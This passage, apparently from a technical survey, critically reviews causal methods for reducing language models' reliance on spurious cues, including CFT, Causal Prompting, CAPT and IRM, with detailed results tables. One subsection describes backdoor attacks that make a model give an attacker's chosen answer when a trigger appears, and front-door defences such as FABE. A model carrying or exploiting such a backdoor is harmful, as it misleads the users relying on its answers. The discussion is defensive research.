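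These estimates also explain why the ID scores are so similar. Only one ID review in ten has a conflicting cue, so even a large improvement on those reviews adds little to the total. On the data-source benchmark, CFT gains about 13 points on conflicting reviews, which raises its ID score by 1.3 points, and loses about 2.3 points on agreeing reviews, which lowers it by 2.1. The net result is the 0.8-point deficit in the first table.

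### The significance tests

Yu and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the data-source benchmark. A paired t-test compares two methods seed by seed and gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Comparison | 90% agreement (ID) | 70% agreement | 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
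| CFT and standard fine-tuning | below 0.05, CFT worse | 0.092 | below 0.05 |
| CFT and SWA | below 0.05, CFT worse | 0.969 | 0.624 |
| CFT and WISE | below 0.05, CFT worse | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| CFT and C alone | 0.204 | 0.277 | 0.189 |
| SWA and standard fine-tuning | 0.667 | 0.089 | 0.060 |

They conclude that CFT is significantly better than standard fine-tuning under the larger shifts, while SWA and WISE are not. At 70% agreement, however, CFT's p-value against standard fine-tuning is 0.092, about the same as SWA's 0.089. At 50%, CFT passes the significance threshold and SWA just misses it, but that does not show that CFT is better than SWA. Comparing the two directly gives no sign that it is. CFT scores 80.32 and SWA 80.34 at 70% agreement, and they score 70.08 and 69.63 at 50%.

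The paper reports no tests at 30% and 10% agreement, on the grounds that the margins are too large to need them. This is reasonable for comparing CFT with standard fine-tuning, where the margins are 8.3 and 11.4 points, but not for comparing it with SWA, where CFT leads by only 1.1 and 1.8 points.

With five seeds, a t-test also has little power, so a high p-value does not mean that two methods perform equally well. More runs might show that CFT has a small, reliable lead over SWA on this benchmark. The p-values also don't apply to the Yelp and Amazon benchmarks, where SWA leads by 4.5 and 3.4 points at 10% agreement.

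### Which part of CFT produces the gain

CFT adds two things to standard fine-tuning, the shared features C and the shuffled local features Φ'. Yu and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the method that help to separate their effects. At 10% agreement they scored as follows:

| What the predictor uses | Yelp | Amazon | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ alone | 19.08 | 12.40 | 12.60 |
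| C and the text's own Φ | 51.07 | 48.00 | 15.05 |
| C alone | 57.75 | 53.40 | 42.25 |
| C and shuffled Φ (full CFT) | 58.40 | 56.40 | 49.22 |

C alone beats standard fine-tuning on every benchmark. It accounts for 93% of CFT's gain on Yelp, 58% on Amazon and 39% on the data-source benchmark. On in-distribution data it scores 92.99, 92.24 and 91.07, at most 0.3 points below standard fine-tuning.

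The method appears to need two different views of the text. When Yu and colleagues made the two views identical, the score at 10% agreement was 37.24, no better than the 37.78 of standard fine-tuning. With identical views, the distance term in the loss for C is always zero, so nothing in training penalizes C for keeping information that only the fine-tuned copy encodes. The result makes it less likely that the gain comes only from adding a small network to BERT. It doesn't establish that C contains causes of the label, because comparison with the frozen copy could also help by limiting how far the features drift during fine-tuning.

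The evidence for the adjustment is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues emphasise that full CFT scores higher than the version that uses C with the text's own Φ, by 7 to 8 points on the suffix benchmarks and 34 on the data-source benchmark. They take this as confirmation that predicting under do(x) helps. But Φ is an average of word vectors, in which the injected strings are easy to detect, so a predictor trained with each text's own Φ can learn the cue directly from it. This apparently happens on the data-source benchmark, where adding Φ to C lowers the score from 42.25 to 15.05, close to the 12.60 of Φ alone.

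Shuffling Φ and leaving it out both remove this shortcut, so comparing full CFT with C alone is the fairer test of the adjustment. Full CFT leads C alone by 0.65 points on Yelp, 3.0 on Amazon and 7.0 on the data-source benchmark. The published algorithm implies that an ideal predictor would ignore the shuffled features. If the trained predictor did so, the lead should be close to zero on all three benchmarks. The Yelp result fits that expectation, but the data-source result does not fit it well.

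The seven-point lead could come from the adjustment itself, from adding random noise during training, or partly from chance across five runs. CFT leads C alone by 1.4 points at 70% agreement (p = 0.277) and by 3.3 points at 50% (p = 0.189), and there is no test at 10%. A more direct experiment would replace Φ' with random vectors of the same size and spread. If the score stayed at about 49, noise would be enough to explain the lead, and the content of other reviews would not matter.

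Another experiment bears on the same question. Yu and colleagues tried taking Φ from layers after the embedding layer, on the data-source benchmark and with three seeds:

| Source of Φ | ID | 50% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 89.92 | 69.77 | 49.36 |
| 1st layer | 91.12 | 68.77 | 45.38 |
| 5th layer | 90.72 | 69.92 | 48.10 |
| 10th layer | 91.22 | 67.93 | 44.21 |
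| Last layer | 91.57 | 68.73 | 46.80 |
| Standard fine-tuning, no Φ | 91.22 | 64.73 | 37.97 |

Taking Φ from the embedding layer gives the best score at 10% agreement, but scores do not fall steadily with depth. The 5th layer does better than the 1st, and the last does better than the 10th. Even with Φ from the last layer, where CFT's assumptions predict the most shortcuts, the method keeps more than three quarters of its gain. The choice of Φ seems to matter less than the causal argument implies, although with only three seeds, some of the differences between layers may be noise.

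### Fitting the exceptions in the training data

The scores on the training set suggest another explanation. A classifier that relied entirely on the cue would get 90% of the training reviews right. To do better, it has to get some of the conflicting reviews right too, either by reading the rest of the text or by memorising individual reviews. On the data-source benchmark, the methods that fit the training set more closely mostly do better after the shift:

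| Method | Training F1 | F1 at 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Φ alone | 90.92 | 12.60 |
| C and the text's own Φ | 91.36 | 15.05 |
| WISE | 92.87 | 31.83 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.01 | 37.78 |
| C alone | 95.60 | 42.25 |
| CFT | 97.46 | 49.22 |
| SWA | 99.99 | 47.41 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, except that CFT and SWA swap places. On Yelp, CFT also has a higher training score than standard fine-tuning (98.69 against 95.96), as does C alone (98.62). CFT may do better under shift partly because it learns more from the minority of training reviews in which the cue is wrong, as SWA does without any causal components.

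The causal account also fits this pattern, since a model with a good representation of the opinion in a review would get the conflicting reviews right. To separate the two explanations, one could train the standard model until its training score matched CFT's and then compare the two models under distribution shift. If most of the gap disappeared, the gain would be due to closer fitting and not to anything specific to C or Φ.

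Yu and colleagues found that the gap between Causal Fine-Tuning (CFT) and standard fine-tuning narrows as the training set grows and becomes insignificant near 7,000 reviews per class. When the cue agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, it is wrong in about 500 of 5,000 reviews per class and about 700 of 7,000. Apparently 200 more exceptions per class are enough for standard fine-tuning to match CFT. This limits the practical value of CFT on these benchmarks, since a developer who could label another 2,000 reviews per class would get the same benefit without changing the training method. Yu and colleagues expect that closing the gap would take more data if the cue were stronger. CFT may therefore be most useful where labels are scarce or the cue has very few exceptions.

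### What changed between the versions

The 2024 version of the paper compared CFT with SWA and WISE on the data-source benchmark, where CFT outperformed both at 10% agreement, but not on the suffix benchmarks. In 2025, Yu and colleagues presented the Yelp results on a conference poster whose only baselines were standard fine-tuning and the frozen model. In the abstract for that version, they claimed that the method "consistently outperforms state-of-the-art domain generalisation baselines".

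Yu and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2026 paper that CFT outperforms "black-box" domain generalisation baselines, meaning methods that don't model causal structure. At 10% agreement, this claim holds on the data-source benchmark, but the scores of SWA, one such baseline, contradict it on the two suffix benchmarks.

The causal graph also changed between the first version and the later ones, but the CFT scores did not. For example, the Yelp scores on the 2025 poster match the earlier ones to two decimal places at every agreement rate. The results came before the graph that now motivates the method, so they can't confirm a prediction made from it. They are evidence that the training procedure works better than standard fine-tuning on these benchmarks, whichever graph is used to justify it.

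### The case for the method and its benchmarks

Yu and colleagues respond to the comparison with SWA by arguing that SWA is a generic regulariser. It makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, whatever the cause of the distribution shift, whereas CFT starts from an explicit account of which features should stay stable. Unlike SWA, CFT lets a developer examine that account and choose a different Φ if it seems wrong for the task.

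This is a good reason to study CFT even where SWA scores higher, but a weaker reason to deploy it, because SWA needs no frozen copy of BERT during training and no other reviews in the batch at prediction time. Any method that changes training may have a regularising effect, so a generic regulariser such as SWA is also the right baseline for deciding whether a gain comes from causal structure. The two methods can be combined by averaging the weights along CFT's training path. If the combination clearly beat SWA alone, that would be better evidence that CFT contributes something specific.

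One objection to the benchmarks is that nobody writes "thexxxx" in a review. Yu and colleagues answer that controlled injection isolates one mechanism. They can set the agreement rate exactly while leaving the rest of each review unchanged, so any change in the score between test sets must come from the cue. With natural data, a drop in performance might also come from new topics, a different writing style or inconsistent labels. Injection also avoids favouring CFT, which data generated from CFT's own graph would do.

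The researchers also considered asking a chatbot to write reviews with a built-in bias. They rejected this because it would be expensive and hard to reproduce, since every seed and agreement rate would need its own edited dataset. A suffix is free to insert and is the same every time.

The controlled injection experiments support the claim that CFT reduces reliance on this kind of cue, but the gain may differ in size for other cues. The filtering in C depends on how differently the two copies of BERT encode the cue, and that difference may not be the same for a made-up string as for a natural cue such as the vocabulary of restaurant reviews. Unlike the injected suffix, natural cues can also carry part of the opinion, as when "cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for beer, so filtering them out could remove information the classifier needs.

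Yu and colleagues report that misleading BERT by altering its input took considerable effort, which they take as a sign that pretrained models already resist many disturbances. They acknowledge that how spurious correlations arise in complex real-world settings remains unclear, and they urge particular care in high-stakes applications.

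## Using an intermediate text as the mediator

In CFT the mediator is a vector of 192 numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether it holds the opinion in a review or the name of the site. Other researchers put a readable text between the input and the answer, such as the reasoning a language model writes before answering, a paraphrase of the input, or a copy of the question with the names removed. A developer can inspect such a text, but inspecting it does not settle whether it meets the front-door conditions.

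### Causal Prompting

Causal Prompting, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as the mediator. The method leaves the language model's weights alone and changes only the prompts, so it also works with closed models. X is the prompt, R is the chain of thought and A is the answer. The confounder U stands for associations between wording and answers that the model picked up in training. The front-door formula is then

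P(A|do(X)) = Σ_r P(r|X) Σ_x P(A|r,x) P(x)

Nobody can list every possible chain or every possible prompt, so the method estimates both factors by sampling.

For the first factor, P(r|X), the model writes 40 chains of thought for the same question. A BERT encoder turns each chain into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into eight groups. The chain nearest the centre of each group represents it, and its probability is the group's share of the 40 chains, so a group of ten chains gets 0.25.

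The second factor is an average over prompts. Zhang and colleagues approximate it by replacing the average prediction over many inputs with the prediction for an average input. Since texts can't be averaged, they put a few retrieved examples in the prompt instead. For each representative chain, the method searches the training set for questions with a similar but wrong chain. It shows the model one to three of these, each with the wrong chain and a corrected one, followed by the test question and the representative chain. The model then writes an improved chain and an answer, and repeats this ten times in total. If five of the ten answers are "negative" and the representative chain has probability 0.25, that chain adds 0.125 to the total for "negative". The method chooses the answer with the highest total across the representative chains.

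Both steps need a measure of how similar two chains are. Ordinary BERT measures this poorly, because it places unrelated chains close together. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tune it by contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes the rest apart. For each chain r, the language model writes a paraphrase r⁺, and the other chains r_j in the training batch serve as contrasts. The loss for this pair is

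−log [ g(r, r⁺) / (g(r, r⁺) + Σ_j g(r, r_j)) ], where g(r, r′) = exp(r·r′ / 0.3)

It is low when the vector for r lies closer to its paraphrase than to the other chains. Leaving out this training lowered the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B from 87.95% to 86.58% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 62.76% to 59.56% on the algebra problems in MATH, a harder set.

The retrieval step doesn't match the formula it is supposed to estimate. The inner sum weights each x by how common it is, regardless of the chain, but the method picks the examples most similar to the chain. Choosing examples at random would come closer to an average over P(x). One of Zhang and colleagues' ablations apparently does this, and it scores 52.99 on MATH, almost ten points below the full method. Well-chosen corrections seem to help the model a good deal, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

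### Results on original and altered questions

The main baseline is self-consistency, in which the model writes 40 reasoning chains and the most common answer is used. On the four of the seven datasets that have no shifted version, Causal Prompting with LLaMA-3 raises accuracy from 82.41 to 87.95 on GSM8K and from 56.61 to 62.76 on MATH. It raises F1 from 75.43 to 78.18 on HotpotQA and from 59.78 to 64.23 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

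The other three tasks have altered test sets. In the sentiment task, the model judges the opinion about one named aspect of a laptop, and the altered reviews reverse that opinion or add opposite opinions about other aspects. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the alterations swap numbers or antonyms or add irrelevant sentences. In fact verification, the altered pairs of claim and evidence express a contrary fact but keep the same relation. All demonstrations come from the original data.

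| Task and model | Voting, ID | Causal Prompting, ID | Voting, OOD | Causal Prompting, OOD | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, LLaMA-2 | 75.24 | 73.04 | 42.62 | 64.73 | 68% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA-3 | 80.56 | 79.78 | 73.53 | 78.69 | 73% |
| Sentiment, GPT-3.5 | 79.94 | 82.29 | 71.83 | 79.02 | 89% |
| Inference, LLaMA-2 | 36.91 | 55.06 | 29.97 | 46.29 | 235% |
| Inference, LLaMA-3 | 76.17 | 76.67 | 57.16 | 58.62 | 8% |
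| Inference, GPT-3.5 | 76.91 | 80.74 | 56.10 | 62.47 | 31% |
| Facts, LLaMA-2 | 77.80 | 89.00 | 69.40 | 77.10 | 92% |
| Facts, LLaMA-3 | 93.40 | 95.40 | 79.10 | 82.30 | 22% |
| Facts, GPT-3.5 | 91.00 | 94.60 | 78.60 | 82.50 | 31% |

Causal Prompting has the higher OOD score in every row, but only the sentiment results appear to show greater robustness. On sentiment, the drop from ID to OOD shrinks from 32.6 points to 8.3 with LLaMA-2, and from 7.0 to 1.1 with LLaMA-3. On the other two tasks, the method also raises the ID scores, so the drop narrows by at most 2.5 points, and with LLaMA-2 it widens. The 235% in the table comes from a baseline that was close to guessing among three options, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

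Zhang and colleagues apply the adjustment only to questions where the winning answer's share of the first vote falls below a threshold. The scores in the table use the best threshold for each model and dataset, which overstates the method's accuracy if they chose the thresholds on the test questions. On these three tasks with LLaMA-3, adjusting every question lowered accuracy sharply. Zhang and colleagues explain that the wrong and corrected chains usually have opposite labels, so the examples can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. This casts some doubt on the causal interpretation, since a good estimate of P(A|do(X)) should work on the easy questions too.

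The full procedure also generates 120 texts per question, compared with 40 for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using equal compute and found that Causal Prompting still did better, while the accuracy of voting levelled off. But the voting baseline doesn't get the labelled corrections, so a fairer control would give it the same pairs of wrong and corrected chains, without clustering or weighting.

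### Does a chain of thought meet the front-door conditions?

The mediator has to carry the whole effect of the input. In Causal Prompting, the test question stays in the prompt when the model writes its final answer, so the model can respond to the question directly and ignore the chain. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, point out that chain-of-thought methods often violate the condition this way. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite findings that a model's answer need not follow from its written reasoning. They take these findings as evidence of a hidden influence U, but the findings are equally good evidence that the prompt affects the answer without going through the chain.

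The other problem is the assumption that U affects the mediator only through the input. Here U consists of associations stored in the model's weights, and the same weights produce the chain. Zhang and colleagues concede in an appendix that U may influence the chain and that further confounders may affect either side of it, but they leave these effects out of their graph.

In the smoking example, suppose the gene also affects tar, so that 90% of carriers who smoke have tar in their lungs, compared with 70% of other smokers, 30% of carriers who don't smoke and 10% of other non-smokers. If everyone were made to smoke, the cancer rate would be 0.67. The observed rate among smokers is 0.78 and the front-door formula gives 0.72, so the formula removes a little over half of the error in this invented case. For a language model, nobody knows how strongly U affects the chain, so the remaining error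 is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong at the last step. They add that grouping many chains makes one biased line of reasoning less likely to dominate, and that the corrected examples limit new bias. The first argument rests on selected examples. Grouping helps against occasional errors but not against a bias that most chains share, because the most common line of reasoning gets the most weight.

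A later application shows U affecting the chain. *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same graph and nearly the same procedure to reduce social bias. In one of its questions, security staff talk to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the model has to say who stole merchandise, with no evidence about either. Of the three representative chains in the paper, one says there is no basis for an answer, and the other two blame the Black receptionist because of a stereotype. The bias is in the reasoning itself, but the graph has no arrow from U to the chain. Yang and colleagues still report better fairness scores with no loss of accuracy, so the corrected examples probably help even when the graph is wrong.

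### Conditioning on the passage

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly address this weakness in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*. They consider questions that come with supporting passages, which they call external knowledge, E. In their graph, E influences both the query Q and the chain C, which violates the ordinary front-door criterion, so they use a conditional version. In this version, an observed set of variables W blocks the back-door paths from Q to C, and Q and W together block those from C to A. C must still carry the whole effect of Q on A.

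With the passage as W, the formula becomes

P(A|do(Q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c|Q,e) Σ_q′ P(A|c,q′,e) P(q′|e)

This does weaken the assumptions, but only for observed confounders. An arrow from U to the chain would still violate the criterion, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged leaving that arrow out. Zhao and colleagues' opening example seems to require that arrow. When asked for an actress's middle name, GPT-3.5 picks the wrong actress in most of its chains, so the error occurs in the reasoning, before the final step.

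There is also a difficulty in how they apply the formula. Because the query is fixed, they drop the sum over q′, which leaves

Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c|Q,e) P(A|c,Q,e)

By the law of total probability, the sum over c equals P(A|Q,e), so the chain disappears from the expression, leaving only a back-door adjustment for the passage. This adjustment does not address U, which was the reason for introducing a mediator.

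The procedure they run is different again. It finds the five entities in the passage most relevant to the question, invents a replacement for each, and swaps in four at a time, which gives five altered passages. The model writes new reasoning chains for each altered passage. The method then scores each original chain by how many of the new chains resemble it and how many of those lead to a different answer. A chain scores high when similar reasoning leads to different answers as the facts change. This is a sensible way to find answers that depend on the passage rather than the model's memory, but the second count measures sensitivity rather than the probability P(A|c,q,e).

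On four question-answering datasets, with LLaMA-3, the method gets an average of 40.62% of answers exactly right. Causal Prompting gets 37.91% and voting 36.31%. Zhao and colleagues also tested robustness on SciQ, a set of science questions, by adding irrelevant text to the passages or shuffling half of the sentences:

| Method | Original passages | Irrelevant text added | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
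| Voting | 60.86 | 56.74 | 58.59 |
| Causal Prompting | 61.59 | 58.74 | 59.79 |
| DeCoT | 62.18 | 61.60 | 61.53 |
| Conditional front-door | 63.12 | 62.29 | 62.17 |

Causal Prompting recovers about half of the loss in both tests. The conditional method more than recovers it, scoring higher on the altered passages than voting does on the original ones. DeCoT, an earlier method, also builds altered passages but relies on a different causal argument, and it scores within a point of the conditional method throughout. The altered passages therefore probably account for most of the robustness, whichever criterion is used with them.

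These experiments also provide a second set of measurements for Causal Prompting, though from researchers with a competing method. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, they find that it beats voting by only 0.1 points of exact match, 51.10 to 51.00. Zhang and colleagues had reported a lead of 16.6 points, 58.20 to 41.60. The test questions and prompts differ, but more than half of the discrepancy comes from the lower voting score in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary example prompts, their GPT-3.5 scored only 2.10 on this dataset, while the much weaker LLaMA-2 scored 41.20. GPT-3.5 seems to have often given its answer in a form that their scoring didn't recognise, in which case part of the 16.6-point lead is due to formatting.

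### Paraphrasing the input to remove a planted cue

A backdoor attack creates a spurious feature on purpose. The attacker tampers with a model so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input and behaves normally otherwise. *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called FABE. A second language model is fine-tuned to rewrite each input as a text with the same meaning, and this text serves as the front-door mediator.

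The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. FABE reduced it from 93.63% to 15.12%, while the best earlier defence reduced it to 66.61%. Liu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 2.91 times, the ratio of the two reductions (78.5 and 27.0 points). Their headline results don't include accuracy on clean inputs, the equivalent of an ID score. Clean accuracy matters because a paraphrase can lose part of the meaning, and a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the remaining answers are right.

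A paraphrase meets the front-door conditions more easily than a chain of thought does. If the classifier reads only the paraphrase, the original input can affect the answer only through it. And because a separate model writes the paraphrase, an attacker who has tampered only with the classifier can influence the paraphrase only through the input. But some triggers are sentence structures or styles, which a faithful paraphrase may preserve. The paraphrase would then pass the trigger on even though it is a valid mediator in the graph. Based on ablations, Liu and colleagues credit both the front-door criterion and the adjustment formula for their results.

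FABE was the state of the art in 2024, but research on backdoors has advanced since then. *BeDKD* (2025) criticises defences that work on the data because they avoid the trigger without removing the backdoor from the model, and the same criticism applies to FABE. Defences that repair the model do remove the backdoor, but according to *BeDKD* they lower accuracy on clean data. *Enhancing Front Door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization* (2026) introduces a newer front-door defence that needs access only to the inputs of a closed model. It reports attack success rates 6.4% lower on average than those of existing causal defences, with comparable accuracy on clean data.

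### Replacing the events before fine-tuning

Gui and Ji also considered a mediator, the logical structure of the question. If a model first worked out this structure and then answered from it alone, the names in the question could not mislead it. But nobody can observe the structure or list the forms it might take. Their method, Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), instead removes the names.

In Gui and Ji's graph, a question X has two causes, the events it mentions (E) and its logical structure (S), and only the structure determines the correct answer Y:

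E → X ← S → Y

Pretraining adds a confounder U that links E to Y. A model pretrained on many texts about smoking and lung cancer may answer a question about them based on those texts, regardless of the numbers in the question. CAPT breaks this link in two steps. In event estimation, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini finds the events and replaces them with placeholders, guided by two or three human-corrected examples. In event intervention, CAPT assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.

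One of Gui and Ji's questions describes an invented world in which a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. The alarm rings with probability 42% if the husband doesn't set it and 51% if he does. Does his setting it make ringing more likely? CAPT would process the question like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini identifies three variables: the husband (1 if he sets the alarm), the wife (1 if she affects it) and the clock (1 if it rings).
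2. The method gives them random letters, say K, D and T.
3. The question now says that K affects D and T, that D affects T, and that T = 1 has probability 42% when K = 0 and 51% when K = 1. It asks whether K = 1 raises the chance that T = 1.
4. The worked solution used in training gets the same letters. Nothing confounds K and T, so the effect is 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09, and the answer is yes.

Swapping the two percentages would make the correct answer no, but the familiar story about alarm clocks would still suggest yes. The version with letters has no familiar story to suggest an answer.

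Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the converted questions using LoRA at rank 64, which trains only adapters. For the baseline, they fine-tuned the same model in the same way on the unconverted questions. At test time, GPT-4o-mini also converts each new question.

They tested on CLadder, whose questions concern causal graphs like the one above, and on PrOntoQA, whose questions need a chain of simple deductions. The ID questions agree with common sense. One OOD set, called anti-sense, swaps events so that the facts become implausible, and the other, called non-sense, replaces them with random strings. With 100 training samples, the accuracies were:

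| Dataset and training target | Method | ID | Anti-sense (OOD) | Non-sense (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answer only | Plain LoRA | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
| | CAPT | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| PrOntoQA, reasoning and answer | Plain LoRA | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 |
| | CAPT | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 |
| CLadder, answer only | Plain LoRA | 67.60 | 60.10 | 55.57 |
| | CAPT | 67.21 | 64.42 | 63.57 |
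| CLadder, reasoning and answer | Plain LoRA | 67.98 | 68.85 | 62.70 |
| | CAPT | 75.96 | 77.98 | 69.43 |

On the anti-sense questions of PrOntoQA, CAPT recovers 58% of the loss when the model learns only the answers and 41% when it also learns the reasoning. It also lowers in-distribution accuracy by 11 to 12 points. Gui and Ji say this drop stays within 3%, but on PrOntoQA that is true only when they train on 90% of the data.

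On CLadder, plain LoRA loses no accuracy on the anti-sense questions when the training data includes reasoning. CAPT still gains seven to nine points on all three sets, which suggests that the letters make the task easier to learn from few examples. With 90% of the data, CAPT no longer has an advantage, scoring 93.08 on ID questions and 94.62 on anti-sense ones, against 95.38 and 95.67 for plain LoRA. On PrOntoQA, plain LoRA still does much worse on anti-sense questions when given more data, scoring 100 on ID questions but 74.00 on anti-sense ones, while CAPT scores 99.50 and 93.00.

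Written reasoning helps even without CAPT. When GPT-4o-mini answers directly, without fine-tuning, its score falls from 83.50 on ordinary PrOntoQA questions to 61.25 on the anti-sense set. When it reasons first, its score falls only from 87.00 to 74.00. Adding worked examples to the reasoning prompt lowers the anti-sense score from 74.00 to 70.05. This matters for Causal Prompting, which relies heavily on examples in the prompt, because examples can introduce associations of their own.

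Choosing the letters at random is the part of CAPT closest to a real intervention, because it resembles randomly assigning patients in a medical trial. Gui and Ji tested it by assigning the letters in alphabetical order instead. The model learned faster at first but ended up significantly worse, apparently because the order of the letters had become a new cue. This test supports a causal step more directly than the ablations of CFT or Causal Prompting do.

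It doesn't explain every result in the table, though. If GPT-4o-mini converted every question perfectly, the fine-tuned model would receive only letters, and changing the events could not affect its accuracy. Yet on both datasets, CAPT with reasoning scores 6.5 points lower on non-sense questions than on ID ones. Either the conversion fails more often on strange names or the test sets differ in more than their events. CAPT also uses a larger model at test time, and the baseline doesn't. Training on randomly lettered questions and testing on unconverted ones would show how much of the gain remains without the larger model at test time.

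CAPT can replace events with letters because a logic puzzle has the same answer whatever its events are called. In a product review, events such as a broken zip or a late delivery convey the opinion, so replacing them with letters would delete the opinion along with the cue. Gui and Ji acknowledge that the method may suppress useful context, and they tested it only on questions with two possible answers.

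## Training on several environments, edited texts and reweighted examples

Outside logic puzzles, a developer seldom knows in advance which words are safe to remove, so they need other evidence about which cues are unstable. This can come from comparing training sets in which a cue has different strengths, from a recorded attribute such as the author of each text, from edited copies of the training texts, or from the mistakes of an earlier model. Methods that use this evidence don't need a mediator, but most need more than the single undivided dataset that CFT reportedly needs.

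### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. The developer first divides the training data into environments, such as one for each hospital or website. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, give the objective as

min over g and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘g), where w minimises R_e(w′∘g) over all w′ in every environment e

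Here g turns a text into features, w classifies those features, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The constraint requires the same w to minimize R_e in each environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the example of telling cows from camels, where g might remove the picture's background colour.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice people use a simpler version called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the model if changing w would lower the loss in any environment:

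min over g of Σ_e [ R_e(g) + λ (dR_e(w·g)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Suppose a site name goes with the expected label in 90% of examples in one environment and 70% in another. A model that used only the site name and trained on both together would treat it as 80% reliable. That estimate is too low for the first environment, where the derivative is −0.14, and too high for the second, where it is +0.14. The two derivatives cancel in the average loss, so standard fine-tuning does not correct the model's reliance on the site name. IRM penalizes the squares of the derivatives, which do not cancel, so it keeps pushing the model away from the site name. A word that is equally reliable in both environments incurs no penalty.

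IRM therefore needs environment labels and a cue whose strength varies between environments. If the site name were 80% reliable in both, IRM would keep it. Because IRMv1 simplifies the original objective, it can also miss invariances that objective was meant to capture.

Most early tests of IRM used toy problems or very simple models. Dranker and colleagues tried it on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They first used an artificial version of the task in which an inserted letter predicted the noisy training labels better than the real rule did. When they reversed the letter's meaning in the test data, the model trained the standard way scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% on the test data, while the model trained with IRM scored 75.4% and 100%.

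With BERT and real sentences, the advantage was much smaller. In one experiment, each hypothesis began with a marker that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The marker matched the label 80% of the time in the ID test and never in the OOD test. Two further experiments used cues that occur naturally in the data. One used wording in the hypothesis alone, such as a negation that suggests a contradiction, and the other used word overlap between the two sentences. These cues had no labelled environments, so the researchers trained a second model on the cue alone and built environments according to how often its guesses were right. For the natural cues, the ID column below covers examples where the cue suggests the right label, and the OOD column covers those where it suggests a wrong one.

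| Cue | Standard, ID | IRM, ID | Standard, OOD | IRM, OOD | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected marker | 93.49 | 92.32 | 79.16 | 83.50 | 30% |
| Hypothesis wording | 97.40 | 91.40 | 62.63 | 65.12 | 7% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 96.67 | 95.44 | 62.66 | 64.12 | 4% |

For hypothesis wording, IRM lowers the score by six points where the cue helps and raises it by two and a half where the cue misleads. Dranker and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fact that BERT never relied on the cue alone. A model trained without the injected marker gets about 90% of the examples right, so the sentences predict the label better than a marker that is right 80% of the time. Scores on misleading examples in the hypothesis experiment are low partly because human annotators disagreed more about those examples, so even a model that ignored the cue would probably make more errors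 on them.

IRM's results varied a lot between random seeds, and with less training data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy. It tended to beat standard fine-tuning only when the cue was common and strong and the training set was large. It did no better than standard fine-tuning on one of two outside challenge sets, and worse on the other. This suggests that IRM helps with the cue that defines the environments but doesn't make the model more robust in general.

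### Why the direction of cause matters

A developer who can name the unwanted influence has a more direct option. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call that influence Z and write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

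If Z is the genre of a film, the predicted rating should stay the same when a review mentions a romance actor instead of a comedian. Nobody observes both versions of a review, so a developer can't directly check whether a predictor meets this definition. But an invariant predictor's outputs also follow a statistical pattern in ordinary data, which training can enforce. This requires a record of Z, or a stand-in for it, for each training text.

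The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text:

| Causal structure | Pattern an invariant predictor must show |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Its output is independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| The text causes the label, and a hidden variable affects both the label and Z | Its output is independent of Z overall |
| The text causes the label, and the label and Z both affect which texts enter the dataset | Its output is independent of Z among texts with the same label |

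The last row also requires that Z add nothing to the prediction beyond this selection effect. Veitch and colleagues enforce either pattern by adding a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The penalty compares the model's outputs for different values of Z, either across the whole dataset or separately for each label, depending on the pattern.

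Choosing the wrong penalty can make a classifier less accurate, as film reviews show. A viewer forms an opinion and then writes the review, so the label causes the text. Suppose that 80% of romance reviews and 20% of horror reviews are positive, with equal numbers of each. A perfect classifier would call 80% of the romance reviews and 20% of the horror reviews positive, so it would incur the overall penalty. To avoid that penalty entirely, a classifier would have to call the same share of reviews positive in both genres, which would limit its accuracy to at most 70%. The penalty applied within each label would be zero for the perfect classifier.

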